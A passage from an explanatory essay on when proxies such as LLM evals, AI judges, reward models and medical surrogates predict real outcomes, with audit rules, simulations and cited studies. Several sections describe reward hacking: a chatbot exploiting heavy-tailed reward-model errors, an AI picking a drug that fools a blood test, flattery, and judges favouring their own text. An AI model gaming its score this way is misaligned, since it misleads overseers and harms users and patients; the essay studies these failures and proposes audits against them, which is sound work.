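corrected R² = 0.216 ÷ (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

The corrected R² is close to the true value on average, but it can be far off for any one log. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes each, with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected estimate about 0.53, but the corrected estimate from a single log was typically off by 0.17.

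The correction goes wrong if both estimates come from the same data. When Schultzberg gave the errors in the two estimates a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appeared as 0.98. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* advises teams to run their AI judges on the data from A/B tests, to see whether users did better with the version the judge scored higher. That is a sensible check on a judge, but a team that uses those scores in this calculation has to allow for the shared errors.

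Past screening can make the relation between eval scores and A/B results look stronger than it is. Many teams A/B test only the changes that passed an earlier eval, so their logs contain only changes that scored well. Those scores can be so similar that the correction subtracts more variation than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this produced an R² of 1 when the true value was 0.6. A team can fix the estimate if it knows the old screening rule.

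### A rule for shipping, dropping or testing

Suppose the team has a good log and a new change with only an eval result. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the corrected log gives a straight line for predicting the effect on users. With the numbers in Schultzberg's example, and all effects in percentage points, the line is:

predicted effect on users = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured eval gain − 0.5)

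The average past change raised the eval score by 0.5 points and the share of solved problems by 0.05 points. The true effect on users typically differs from the effect predicted from the eval score by 0.22 points, partly because the eval is noisy and partly because eval gains don't perfectly track gains for users.

A change that gains 1 point on the eval has a predicted effect on users of about 0.10 points. That is less than half the typical error, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the change does not help users. If the team accepts at most a 10 per cent risk of this, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 times the typical error, because a tenth of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. The change therefore needs a predicted effect of 0.28 points, or an eval gain of 2.94 points. This minimum gain is a surrogate threshold effect, which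 cancer researchers also calculate.

The same reasoning gives a lower threshold. If the eval score falls by 3.02 points or more, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that the change would have helped. The full rule is:

- Ship the change if its eval gain is at least 2.94 points.
- Drop it if its eval gain is −3.02 points or lower.
- Run an A/B test if the gain lies in between.

With an R² of 0.6, the team can use this rule to ship 14 per cent of changes and drop 6 per cent, but still has to test the other 80 per cent. The table shows how these percentages depend on R², at the same 10 per cent risk.

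| True R² | Ship above (points) | Shipped | Dropped | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even at an R² of 0.9, about the level of the best cancer surrogates, more than half of the changes need an A/B test. A more precise eval helps somewhat. At an R² of 0.6, halving the eval's random error lowers the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

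The 10 per cent risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Changes well above it are safer, so only about 5 per cent of all shipped changes fail to help. If a team keeps revising each change until its score just clears the threshold, that rate could rise towards 10 per cent, because the shipped changes will cluster where the risk is highest. The rule also limits only how often shipped changes fail, so a few failures could still do a great deal of damage.

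These figures are for a team that knows the true relation, but in practice a team has to estimate it. Schultzberg simulated teams that set the limit at 5 per cent and had logs of 100 past changes. On average the teams stayed below the limit, but one in five exceeded it. With logs of 400 past changes, 6 per cent of teams exceeded it.

### When the AI judge makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that passes or fails each reply. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. In Schultzberg's example these are 90 and 95 per cent. If they are the same for the old and new versions, every effect on the eval shrinks by the same factor:

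0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85

A true gain of 2.0 points then appears as 1.7. This is harmless if the team uses the same judge throughout, because the R² and the direction of every effect don't change, and the team learns its thresholds on the reduced scale.

It is much worse if the judge is less accurate on one version than on the other. Suppose 63 per cent of the old version's replies are good and 65 per cent of the new version's are, but the share of good replies that the judge recognises as good is 3 percentage points lower for the new version.

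| | Good replies | Sensitivity | Replies the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 90% | 58.55% |
| New version, equal accuracy | 65% | 90% | 60.25% |
| New version, lower sensitivity | 65% | 87% | 58.30% |

A true gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25, even though the judge gives the correct verdict on about 91 per cent of the replies, which most teams would consider good agreement. The error comes from a small difference in the judge's accuracy between the versions, which an overall agreement rate can't show.

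Such a difference could arise if the new version writes in a style that the judge tends to mark down. Schultzberg also cites evidence that AI models favour text they generated themselves, so replacing the model behind a product is more likely to cause this difference than rewording its instructions. Adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The team should instead have people label samples from both versions and calculate the judge's accuracy separately for each. If the team knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ between versions by no more than 3 points, an apparent loss of 0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2.

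### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article. He used part of the archive and removed the tests from a period when the randomisation had failed. He also excluded headlines with too few views and kept one comparison per article test, which left 183 headline changes. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

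Reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise was not the main problem. Even after correcting for it, R² was only 0.023. Shipping a headline at 10 per cent risk would have required a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100. Under the rule, nothing shipped and all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

There was little reason to expect these ratings to predict clicks, because a headline that makes its point clearly may leave readers with no need to click. The result shows that measuring a proxy precisely doesn't help if it's a proxy for the wrong thing, and that the rule falls back on testing when the proxy is useless. It doesn't show that AI judges can't predict clicks, because Schultzberg asked this one about something else. A judge that rated how tempting each headline was might have done better.

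Despite the low R², the judge may still have been right about what serves readers, because clicks are only a proxy for that. A reader who learns the point from the headline may be better off than one who has to click to find it. Schultzberg divided the headlines into ten kinds of change. The highest R² for any kind was 0.15, but each kind had only 9 to 27 examples, too few to establish a relation or rule one out.

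### What companies have found

Few companies have published a change's effects on both evals and users. Schultzberg cites one exception, the digital bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares ten versions of an assistant for customers waiting for a bank card with the original, which could only look up information or transfer the customer to a human. The two versions with the largest eval gains cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points, and customers' ratings rose by as much as 37 points. A version with almost no eval gain had almost no effect on ratings.

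Gupta and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but don't give a figure. The ten versions are not independent, because the team kept adding abilities, such as issuing a replacement card. It also used the evals to exclude weak versions. Gains of 20 points are much easier to detect and predict than the gains of 1 or 2 points in Schultzberg's example. So the study supports using evals to develop a much better assistant, but is weaker evidence that they can settle decisions about small gains. On four of the evals, the bank's AI judges matched its analysts' labels only 73 to 89 per cent of the time, so a useful correlation doesn't seem to require near-perfect agreement between judges and analysts.

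The results for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, are less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 complete A/B tests and found no statistically significant associations after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Some associations changed direction between phases of the project. Models that more often declined to suggest an edit tended to leave programmers with more accepted code in the first phase but less in the second.

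One benchmark gave a more consistent result. Models with a better ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions on it also had fewer suggestions dismissed by real programmers, with rank correlations of −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second. But each phase had at most ten A/B tests, and the interval for the second correlation included zero. A real relation could easily be missed with so few tests, especially since Gong and colleagues did not correct for noise. The company had also put most of the models through offline checks before testing them on users.

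Tests of the final Copilot model suggest that an eval of the model alone can miss much of what affects users. Offline, the model completed 82 per cent of multi-line coding tasks correctly, up from 76 per cent for its predecessor. But when programmers received it without other changes, they dismissed 12 per cent more suggestions than the control group and kept about 12 per cent less of the suggested code after five minutes. The two comparisons used different baselines, because the control group also had a separate model for completing code. The engineers then changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions. With the same model, dismissals fell to 10 per cent below the control group's, though that fall was not significant after adjustment for the number of measures.

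*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a closer relation. It describes an AI system that proposes changes for a company to test. A separate AI model scored the proposals. Its overall score had a correlation of 0.67 with the online results (R² of 0.45), and its correctness score had a correlation of 0.74 (R² of 0.55). Under Schultzberg's rule, these R² values would leave most decisions to A/B tests.

Reports that an AI can pick the winner of an A/B test call for more caution. Public catalogues of such tests consist mostly of successes, so a judge that always chose the changed page would be right about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, according to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026). That judge would not help anyone decide what to ship, because it would approve every change. At Spotify, only about 12 per cent of experiments produce a winner, according to Bellato, Schultzberg and Ankargren in *Beyond Winning*,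 so the same judge would be right about one time in eight there.

### Mixing unlike changes

Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the next change belongs to the same intervention class as those in the log. If a team combines different kinds of changes because it has few of each, the combined data can show a relation that doesn't exist.

Suppose one kind of change lowers both the eval score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and another kind raises both by 3 points. Within each kind, the effects on the score and the outcome vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so the eval can't help the team choose between changes of the same kind. R² in the combined log is still 0.81, but only because of the difference between the two kinds, which the team could already tell apart.

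Schultzberg also simulated a more realistic mixture, in which R² was 0.72 for changes to a system's instructions, 0.02 for replacements of its model, and 0.27 for the combined log. A rule based on that log, with a 5 per cent limit, shipped about a tenth of the model replacements, and 10.6 per cent of those failed to help. A rule based on model replacements alone would have required an eval gain of 13.5 points, so all of them would have gone to A/B tests.

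At Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours. They used it to score each new version's replies in 4,832 stored conversations, then compared the scores with A/B tests of how much people used the assistant over seven days. The classifier confidently predicted the wrong direction in only eight of 286 early comparisons. In the next 90, however, it was wrong in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability levels. In a further 113, it was wrong in 31 of the 32 comparisons between models of different levels where it gave a clear answer, but it never predicted the wrong direction for models at the same level.

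A formula that combined the classifier's score with the models' capability levels and other information made no such errors in the last two batches. This result is more convincing because Li and colleagues fixed the formula before those tests began, but they decided to separate the capability levels only after seeing the outcomes. In the last batch, the A/B tests confirmed 58 of the formula's 75 predictions of a clear effect. Among models at the same capability level, the formula was hardly better than the classifier alone.

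Li and colleagues recommend using the formula to choose which versions to A/B test, but advise against using it to launch versions automatically. They also point out that using the assistant is not the same as benefiting from it, since someone may return because the first answer didn't help.

A team can separate only the kinds of change it knows about. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five belonged to a hidden group with a weaker relation. The estimate of R² for the whole log was accurate, but 26 per cent of the shipped changes failed to help, when the limit was 10 per cent.

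### How acting on the proxy stops the evidence

Before a team adopts the rule, it has both an eval result and an A/B test result for every change in its log. Afterwards, it learns the effect on users only for the changes it still A/B tests. It gets no outcome data on the changes it ships or drops based on the eval alone.

The eval score may then stop predicting benefit to users without anyone noticing. For example, developers may find ways to raise the score that do nothing for users, and changes that use them will tend to have the large score gains that qualify for shipping. Schultzberg proves that, without further assumptions, the remaining A/B tests can't rule this out. Whatever their results, the failure rate among the shipped changes could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

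He simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, eval gains beyond 2 points reduce the benefit to users. The company still ships about 19 changes per period, but 31 per cent of them now fail to help, three times the promised limit. Some of the affected changes still go through A/B tests, but a statistical monitor of those tests detects the shift in fewer than 2 per cent of simulated runs.

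The remedy is to pick a random share of the changes that the rule would ship and A/B test them anyway. The random choice makes these audited changes representative of all the shipped ones. In the support example, shipped changes should raise the share of solved problems by 0.38 points on average, so a clear shortfall among the audited changes is a warning. When the simulated company audited 40 per cent of its shipped changes, it detected the break in 96 per cent of runs, typically after three or four periods, and then returned to testing everything. This reduced the average number of harmful changes shipped after the break from 59 to 23.

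Auditing requires some of the A/B tests that the rule was meant to avoid. In the support example, the rule avoids about 20 tests per hundred changes, and auditing 40 per cent of the shipped changes adds back five or six. But an audit need not delay a release, because the team can give most users the new version while a small group keeps the old one. A lower audit rate also works but takes longer to reveal a problem, and Schultzberg does not settle which rate is best. A team that worries about losing good ideas can also audit some of the changes it would drop.

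Meta's researchers ran an A/B test on every one of those versions, which is how they discovered that their classifier had failed. If the company had launched new models based on the classifier's score alone, it would have had no comparison to reveal the mistake. Its tests took seven days, but a hospital that audited its AI on ten-year survival could rely on a broken proxy for years.

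## What happens to a proxy when an AI chooses by it?

Trials and A/B tests mostly judge a treatment or change that somebody has already chosen. The hospital's AI uses a proxy earlier, to make the choice itself. It compares many treatments for each patient and picks the one with the best predicted result. Predictions that are accurate on average across the options can still be badly wrong about the chosen treatment, because a treatment can rank first if it is good or if its predicted result is too high.

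### High accuracy and the worst choice

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study searches that use a model's predictions in place of expensive measurements. They prove that choosing by a nearly perfect model can lead to the worst possible choice. Suppose 500 of 1,000 treatments work (a true value of 1) and 500 don't (a true value of 0). A model predicts 999 of the values exactly but predicts 1.1 for one treatment that doesn't work. Its R² is 0.995, yet anyone who picks the treatment with the highest prediction gets the one it got wrong.

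A model can also predict poorly and still choose well. If it predicts 0 and 3 for two treatments whose true values are 0 and 1, its R² is −7, but it picks the better treatment because choosing well depends on the order of the scores. Ma and Zhao show that for a model's picks to come within a given margin of the best option on every possible list, the model must never rank two options in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than that margin.

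### The selection tax

The selection tax is how much we should expect the top-scoring option to be overrated, given that we picked it for its score. Suppose an AI predicts how much each of 100 treatment plans would raise a patient's chance of surviving ten years. Its predictions are right on average but typically off by 2 percentage points, and all the plans are equally good. The top-scoring plan is then simply the one the AI overrated most. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that plan will look about 5 percentage points better than it is.

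Ma and Zhao give limits for the tax, where σ is the typical error, N is the number of options and z(N) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N:

lower limit = 0.63 × z(N) × σ

upper limit = 2 × √(ln N) × σ

| Options | Lower limit | Equally good options, independent normal errors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 2.5σ | 4.3σ |
| 10,000 | 2.4σ | 3.9σ | 6.1σ |

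The upper limit holds for any errors that average zero for each option and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The lower limit holds only for the special case in the middle column. If the options really differ, the tax is smaller and may be close to zero.

Selecting the plan with the highest score is still useful, even though the score overestimates the benefit. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 scores will then be about 7 points above the average, and the patient will gain about half that, 3.5 points, over a plan picked at random. The hospital can correct the forecast by halving every plan's distance from the average, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But this correction assumes that errors among the highest scores follow the same pattern as errors elsewhere.

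### How a rare error reaches the top

Suppose a check of randomly chosen treatments finds that the model badly overrates 1 in 1,000. This sounds safe, but the AI may choose from a list of 1,000. If errors occur independently, the chance that the list contains at least one badly overrated treatment is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

If badly overrated treatments always outscore the others, the AI will choose one for 63 per cent of patients. With lists of 100, it will choose one for about 10 per cent.

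When an AI chooses the options a proxy scores highest, errors on those options do the most harm, and errors on low-scoring options do none. Ma and Zhao built two models by the same method. A check on randomly chosen options could not distinguish them, because they overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of those options. But when each model picked from lists of 1,000, one never chose an overrated option and the other always did.

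Materials science may already have had a failure of this kind. Ma and Zhao describe an automated laboratory that followed a model's rankings and reported dozens of new compounds. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known.

### Auditing the winners

Ma and Zhao's remedy is to check the options that the model selects:

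1. Draw a new list of options like those the model will face in use.
2. Let the model pick its favourite.
3. Measure the true value of that pick only.
4. Repeat, and count how often the pick is badly overrated.

If we check about 300 of the model's picks and find none badly overrated, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model badly overrates at most 1 per cent of its picks. We could instead check options at random, but if the model picks from lists of 100, the same assurance would require showing that it badly overrates no more than about 1 option in 10,000. That takes some 30,000 measurements.

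This audit shows that the winners are about as good as the model predicted, but the model may still have passed over something much better. Ruling that out takes far more measurements, at least 5,990 in one of Ma and Zhao's examples, with lists of 100 and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent. They also prove that no other audit design can do substantially better in the worst case.

Ma and Zhao tested their audits on three tasks where the true value of every option was known. The options were 1,152 settings of one learning algorithm, 576 settings of another, and 15,625 designs for an image-recognition network. Across 432 models, they compared three ways of predicting how much a user would lose by trusting the model's picks. The audit measure was how often a random option clearly beat the winner of a separate list. Its rank correlation with the actual loss was between 0.89 and 0.99, or between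 0.80 and 0.94 with only 120 rounds of auditing. A second measure, how often the model reversed two random options whose true values clearly differed, had correlations between 0.56 and 0.86. R² had correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that the audit measure had an advantage because it comes close to measuring the loss directly. The more useful finding is that R² was a poor predictor of loss for the network designs, where its correlation was below 0.4.

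Auditing also saved work. Finding a network design in the top 1 per cent with an audited model took one 25th as many measurements as random search, or about one 14th after counting training and auditing over 100 designs. A better search method without a model might have narrowed the gap.

An audit covers one trained model and one source of options, so it no longer holds when developers retrain the model or the options change. Ma and Zhao moved their network models to two new sets of images, and a new audit of 120 picks gave a valid guarantee in all 24 cases. The new audit has to use real measurements, because a search that counts the model's predictions as measurements can favor the worse of two options with complete confidence, even when neither has been measured.

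The hospital can't copy this procedure directly, because one patient's survival is very weak evidence of whether a treatment was a good choice. Under Ma and Zhao's allowance for noisy measurements, an audit with one patient per pick would leave a margin of 122 percentage points on the guaranteed chance of survival, so it would guarantee nothing. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 600 similar patients per pick, or 72,000 patients for 120 picks.

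Auditing the average would be more practical. The hospital could follow a random 1,000 of the AI's patients and compare the share still alive at ten years with the share the AI predicted. This would measure how much the AI overestimates survival on average, to within about 3 percentage points. The audit could miss a treatment that is disastrous for a few patients, and it would still take ten years.

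### When the AI works on the score

In all these examples, the options and their errors existed before the AI chose. An AI can also alter the options to raise the score. Suppose the hospital's blood test detects the protein with an antibody. An AI that tries drug combinations and keeps whatever improves the reading might find a drug that stops the antibody from binding. The reading would then be normal while the tumour kept growing. With enough attempts, the AI could find such a drug without understanding the test.

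This kind of exploitation needs different remedies from chance overrating. A second blood sample will probably correct a reading that was low by chance, but if a drug interferes with the test, the second sample will be wrong in the same way, and the hospital needs a different measurement, such as a scan. The test's error rate on past treatments also doesn't predict how often it will be wrong about the AI's choices, because the AI keeps producing treatments that interfere with the test.

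Both problems come under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. This may improve its research at first, but eventually the staff flood journals with variations of the same paper. The usual wording is too strong as a universal law, because doctors have treated blood pressure as a target for decades and lowering it still prevents strokes.

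The best-studied case in AI is the reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score a chatbot's answers. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues as evidence of over-optimisation. In that study, the chatbot's true performance began to fall as training moved it too far from its original behaviour.

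### Why extreme errors matter most

Whether a very high score suggests that a treatment is good depends largely on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of all treatments are good, with a true value of 1, and half are useless, with a value of 0. Each treatment's score is its true value plus an error. The table shows the chance that a treatment with a given score is good, for four kinds of error.

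| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) errors | Normal errors, twice as large for useless treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% | under 0.1% |

A good treatment scores 10 only if its error is 9, and a useless one only if its error is 10. With normal errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than one of 9, so a treatment that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are comparatively common, an error of 10 is nearly as likely as one of 9, so a score of 10 is little evidence that the treatment is good. In the last column, errors large enough to produce a score of 10 occur almost only among useless treatments.

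*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for an AI that generates many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. If the errors in the scores are normal and unrelated to quality, generating more candidates keeps improving the choice. With Laplace errors the improvement levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors the choice eventually becomes no better than a random one. If the errors are largest for poor candidates, the choice can become worse than random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows that a wrong answer can get the highest score even if wrong answers score lower on average, provided their scores are spread widely enough.

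Light-tailed errors can also be dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where large errors occur with low true values. In that case, pushing up the score drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the errors have lighter tails.

Kwa and colleagues found the scores of two real reward models roughly consistent with light tails, but warned that the errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of the scores were at least as good as the average answer, and the six exceptions were all in programming. With one model, accuracy was highest when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing from 32. With three others, choosing from 32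 was worse than choosing at random, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

Over-optimisation was therefore uncommon in these tests but severe where it occurred. Lists of 32 are also short, and Gui and colleagues prove that results from lists of one length can't rule out a decline on longer lists.

### How to limit over-optimisation

The simplest limit is to let the AI choose from fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find the number of candidates at which accuracy started to fall, set a cap there, and tested it on the other half. In the six programming cases, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with choosing from 32 answers. A selection rule that doesn't always take the top score did about as well. Setting the cap requires knowing which answers are correct, so it needs true outcomes, as an audit does.

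Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a chatbot could answer normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 10 points, even though its behaviour would hardly have changed and its users would gain nothing.

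Another approach is to correct the score before the AI optimises it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should label when they can label only a few. A sample of ordinary outputs seldom contains the ones that the score overrates, but training will make them common. Their method therefore samples outputs the AI would probably produce after training, including some it would produce only if the score were slightly different.

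In their simplified model, each label corrects the score of only one output. Suppose the score overrates 100 bad outputs, which together make up 1 per cent of what the AI normally produces. By my calculation from their formulas, about 1,500 labels chosen by their method would very probably correct all 100. Even 7,000 labels on the AI's normal outputs would very probably miss enough of the 100 for strong optimisation to make bad outputs common.

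Dandapanthula and colleagues, most of whom worked at the medical software company Abridge, also tested the method on AI-written clinical notes and on a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. In both cases the method reduced exploitation of the score, whereas labelling ordinary outputs did not. The theory assumes that the original score is never too far from the experts' judgement, an assumption that can't usually be verified.

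*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining limits on optimisation with changes to the score. Limiting optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable score, and even a repaired score can fail if the optimisation is strong enough. For the hospital, this would mean restricting which treatments the AI may choose and also checking the survival of patients who receive the treatments it favours.

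### Must maximising a proxy end in harm?

Some theorists make the stronger claim that anyone who keeps maximising an incomplete proxy will eventually do harm. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that if a proxy leaves out some of the things people value, and everything valuable competes for the same limited resources, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. This happens because the optimiser can raise the proxy by taking resources from any omitted feature that is still above that level.

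Neth illustrates this with a world where only happiness and beauty matter and total value is their sum. Resources allow any combination that satisfies:

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

The best combination is about 3.3 each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.6. A planner who measures only happiness ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the planner lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, the planner still raises the total from 4 to 4.25.

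Driving the omitted features to their minimum is therefore not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition under which the harm can grow without limit. Neth objects that their result applies only if some omitted feature can fall low enough, which may be impossible. The condition also excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level.

He proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some feature the proxy omits matters so much that reducing it to its minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever happened to everything else. Maximising the proxy must then eventually do harm. The condition is plausible in medicine. If the hospital's proxy ignores the kidneys, no protein reading, however good, would make up for destroying them.

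Even so, the theorem describes the end result of optimisation, and Neth stresses that it does not indicate how soon the harm begins. The harm also depends on which options the AI has. An AI that can choose only among thirty approved drugs at standard doses may have no way to destroy most patients' kidneys, however hard it searches, while an AI that designs molecules has far fewer such limits.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will break, so developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They consider it the plausible default that strong optimisation will turn the proxy against its purpose, because a better result is possible only under narrow conditions.

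Their argument about the breaking point is convincing, and Gui and colleagues' proof about longer lists supports it. The claim about the default is harder to assess. Most reward models in Gui and colleagues' tests did not get worse, but picking one answer from 32 is mild optimisation compared with training an AI on a score. I think harm is avoidable in principle, since a proxy that always ranks the options correctly is safe to maximise, but the scores alone can't show that a proxy does this.

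Neth discusses a more modest remedy, stopping optimisation once things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This could work in public policy if people notice the decline quickly. But the hospital might not notice a fall in ten-year survival until thousands of patients had received the treatment, so it would need to set its limits beforehand.

### Familiar drugs chosen for unknown reasons

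Researchers have validated medical proxies on treatments that people chose. Whether that evidence covers an AI's choices depends on what the AI does differently.

If an AI prescribes only approved drugs at standard doses, past trials in similar patients still apply even when nobody can explain its choices, because a drug acts the same way in a given patient whoever prescribed it.

However, trial results are averages, and the AI decides which patients get the drug. Suppose a drug normalises the protein in an extra 20 of every 100 patients and saves 6 of them. These averages combine two equally common types of patient.

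| Main source of the protein | Extra patients with normal protein, per 100 treated | Extra survivors, per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 10 | 12 |
| Inflammation | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 6 |

Doctors can't tell the two types apart, but the AI can by using a faint pattern in the scans. If the AI gives the drug to the patients whose protein will improve most, the effect on the protein rises from 20 to 30 per 100, and the number of lives saved falls from 6 to zero. The drug and the patients are both familiar, so comparing the patients' ages and cancer stages with those in the trials would not reveal the problem.

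A strong correlation between protein and survival would not rule this out. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where the treatment improves the proxy and worsens the outcome in everyone, even though the correlation between the two can be arbitrarily close to 1. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) adds that ruling out the paradox for the average patient doesn't protect every individual. A treatment can harm some people even if it worsens nobody's proxy and a better proxy harms nobody. If the AI happens to give the drug mostly to those people, its policy will be harmful even though the drug is safe on average.

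Many errors in the proxy don't change the decision. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* shows that a biased estimate of a treatment's effect does no harm unless the bias reverses the sign. Suppose drug A saves six more patients per hundred than drug B. If the AI uses the proxy and estimates three or twelve, it still picks drug A. When two drugs are almost equally good, the AI may well pick the wrong one, but the mistake makes little difference to patients.

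For familiar drugs, the evidence from old trials should carry over reasonably well if the AI chooses patients by characteristics that the trials recorded. Researchers can also use those trials to check for problems, because some of the patients received by chance the drug that the AI would have picked. If the AI relies on information that no trial recorded, even a well-validated proxy may be wrong about the AI's choices.

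### Treatments that the AI invents

The hospital has to assume that an invented drug belongs to the same intervention class as earlier drugs. The AI's search makes this assumption riskier because it favours drugs with unusually large effects on the proxy.

The ten invented drugs used earlier to illustrate trial-level surrogacy normalised the protein in an extra 2 to 20 patients per hundred. Suppose the AI designs a drug that does so in an extra 40. The line fitted to the ten drugs predicts 15 extra survivors per hundred, with an interval from about 9 to 21. The whole interval is well above zero, even though none of the ten had more than half this effect on the protein. The interval allows for error in the line's slope, but not for the possibility that the relationship is not linear at larger effects or that the new drug works differently from the ten.

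One reply is that the AI only moderately worsens an old problem, because human chemists also select by proxies. They screen many compounds for their effect on a laboratory reading and develop the most promising, so past trials already reflect some overrating. If each past drug was the best of 100 compounds and the AI picks the best of 10,000, the expected overrating rises only from 2.5 to 3.9 times the typical error, provided the errors are normally distributed.

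The reply works for an AI that screens a longer list of similar compounds. It is much weaker for one that repeatedly redesigns a compound to improve the reading, because the search can end with a compound very different from any that people have tested. The evidence from earlier drugs may justify a trial of such a compound, but not a prediction that it will lengthen lives. The same caution applies if the AI chooses a combination of six familiar drugs that no trial has tested.

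### How much is a known mechanism worth?

Knowing a treatment's mechanism, or how it produces its effect, can help researchers decide which earlier drugs are comparable, which organs to monitor and which patients might react differently. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to monitor more broadly and has less reason to group a new drug with old ones.

But a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a drug works, because people can find one for many drugs that fail. Doctors could explain why suppressing extra heartbeats should save lives, but the drugs that suppressed them killed patients in the CAST trial. Suppose 30 of 100 new drugs lengthen life, and researchers can give a plausible mechanism for 27 of those 30 and for 49 of the other 70. Learning that a drug has a plausible mechanism then raises its chance of working only from 30 to 36 per cent.

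A mechanism is more useful if it makes a surprising prediction that researchers can test. Suppose each drug's proposed mechanism predicts which patients will respond. If the prediction is right for 18 of the 30 drugs that work and 7 of the 70 that don't, a drug that passes this test has a 72 per cent chance of working. The result would be just as informative if an AI had made the prediction without explaining it.

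Asking the AI to explain the mechanism behind its choice may not help much. If developers train it to give explanations that doctors find convincing, the doctors' approval becomes another proxy. The AI can produce many explanations and offer the most persuasive one, which, as with other proxies, tends to be less sound than it appears.

How much the hospital loses without a mechanism depends on what other evidence it has. Ma and Zhao's audit doesn't require knowing how the model works, because it measures the results of the model's picks. When the AI prescribes a familiar drug, trials have already measured survival, and people may know how the drug works even if they don't know why the AI chose it, so the hospital loses little. A new drug has no survival results, and a well-tested mechanism would be one of the few reasons to believe that other drugs' results apply to it. If nobody can supply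 one, the hospital should use the drug only in a trial that follows patients to the true outcome.

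## Has medical AI that did well on proxies helped patients?

Hospitals already use many AI products, but for most of them nobody has published a test of whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials linked to each AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
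|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as their main measure. Radiology has 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

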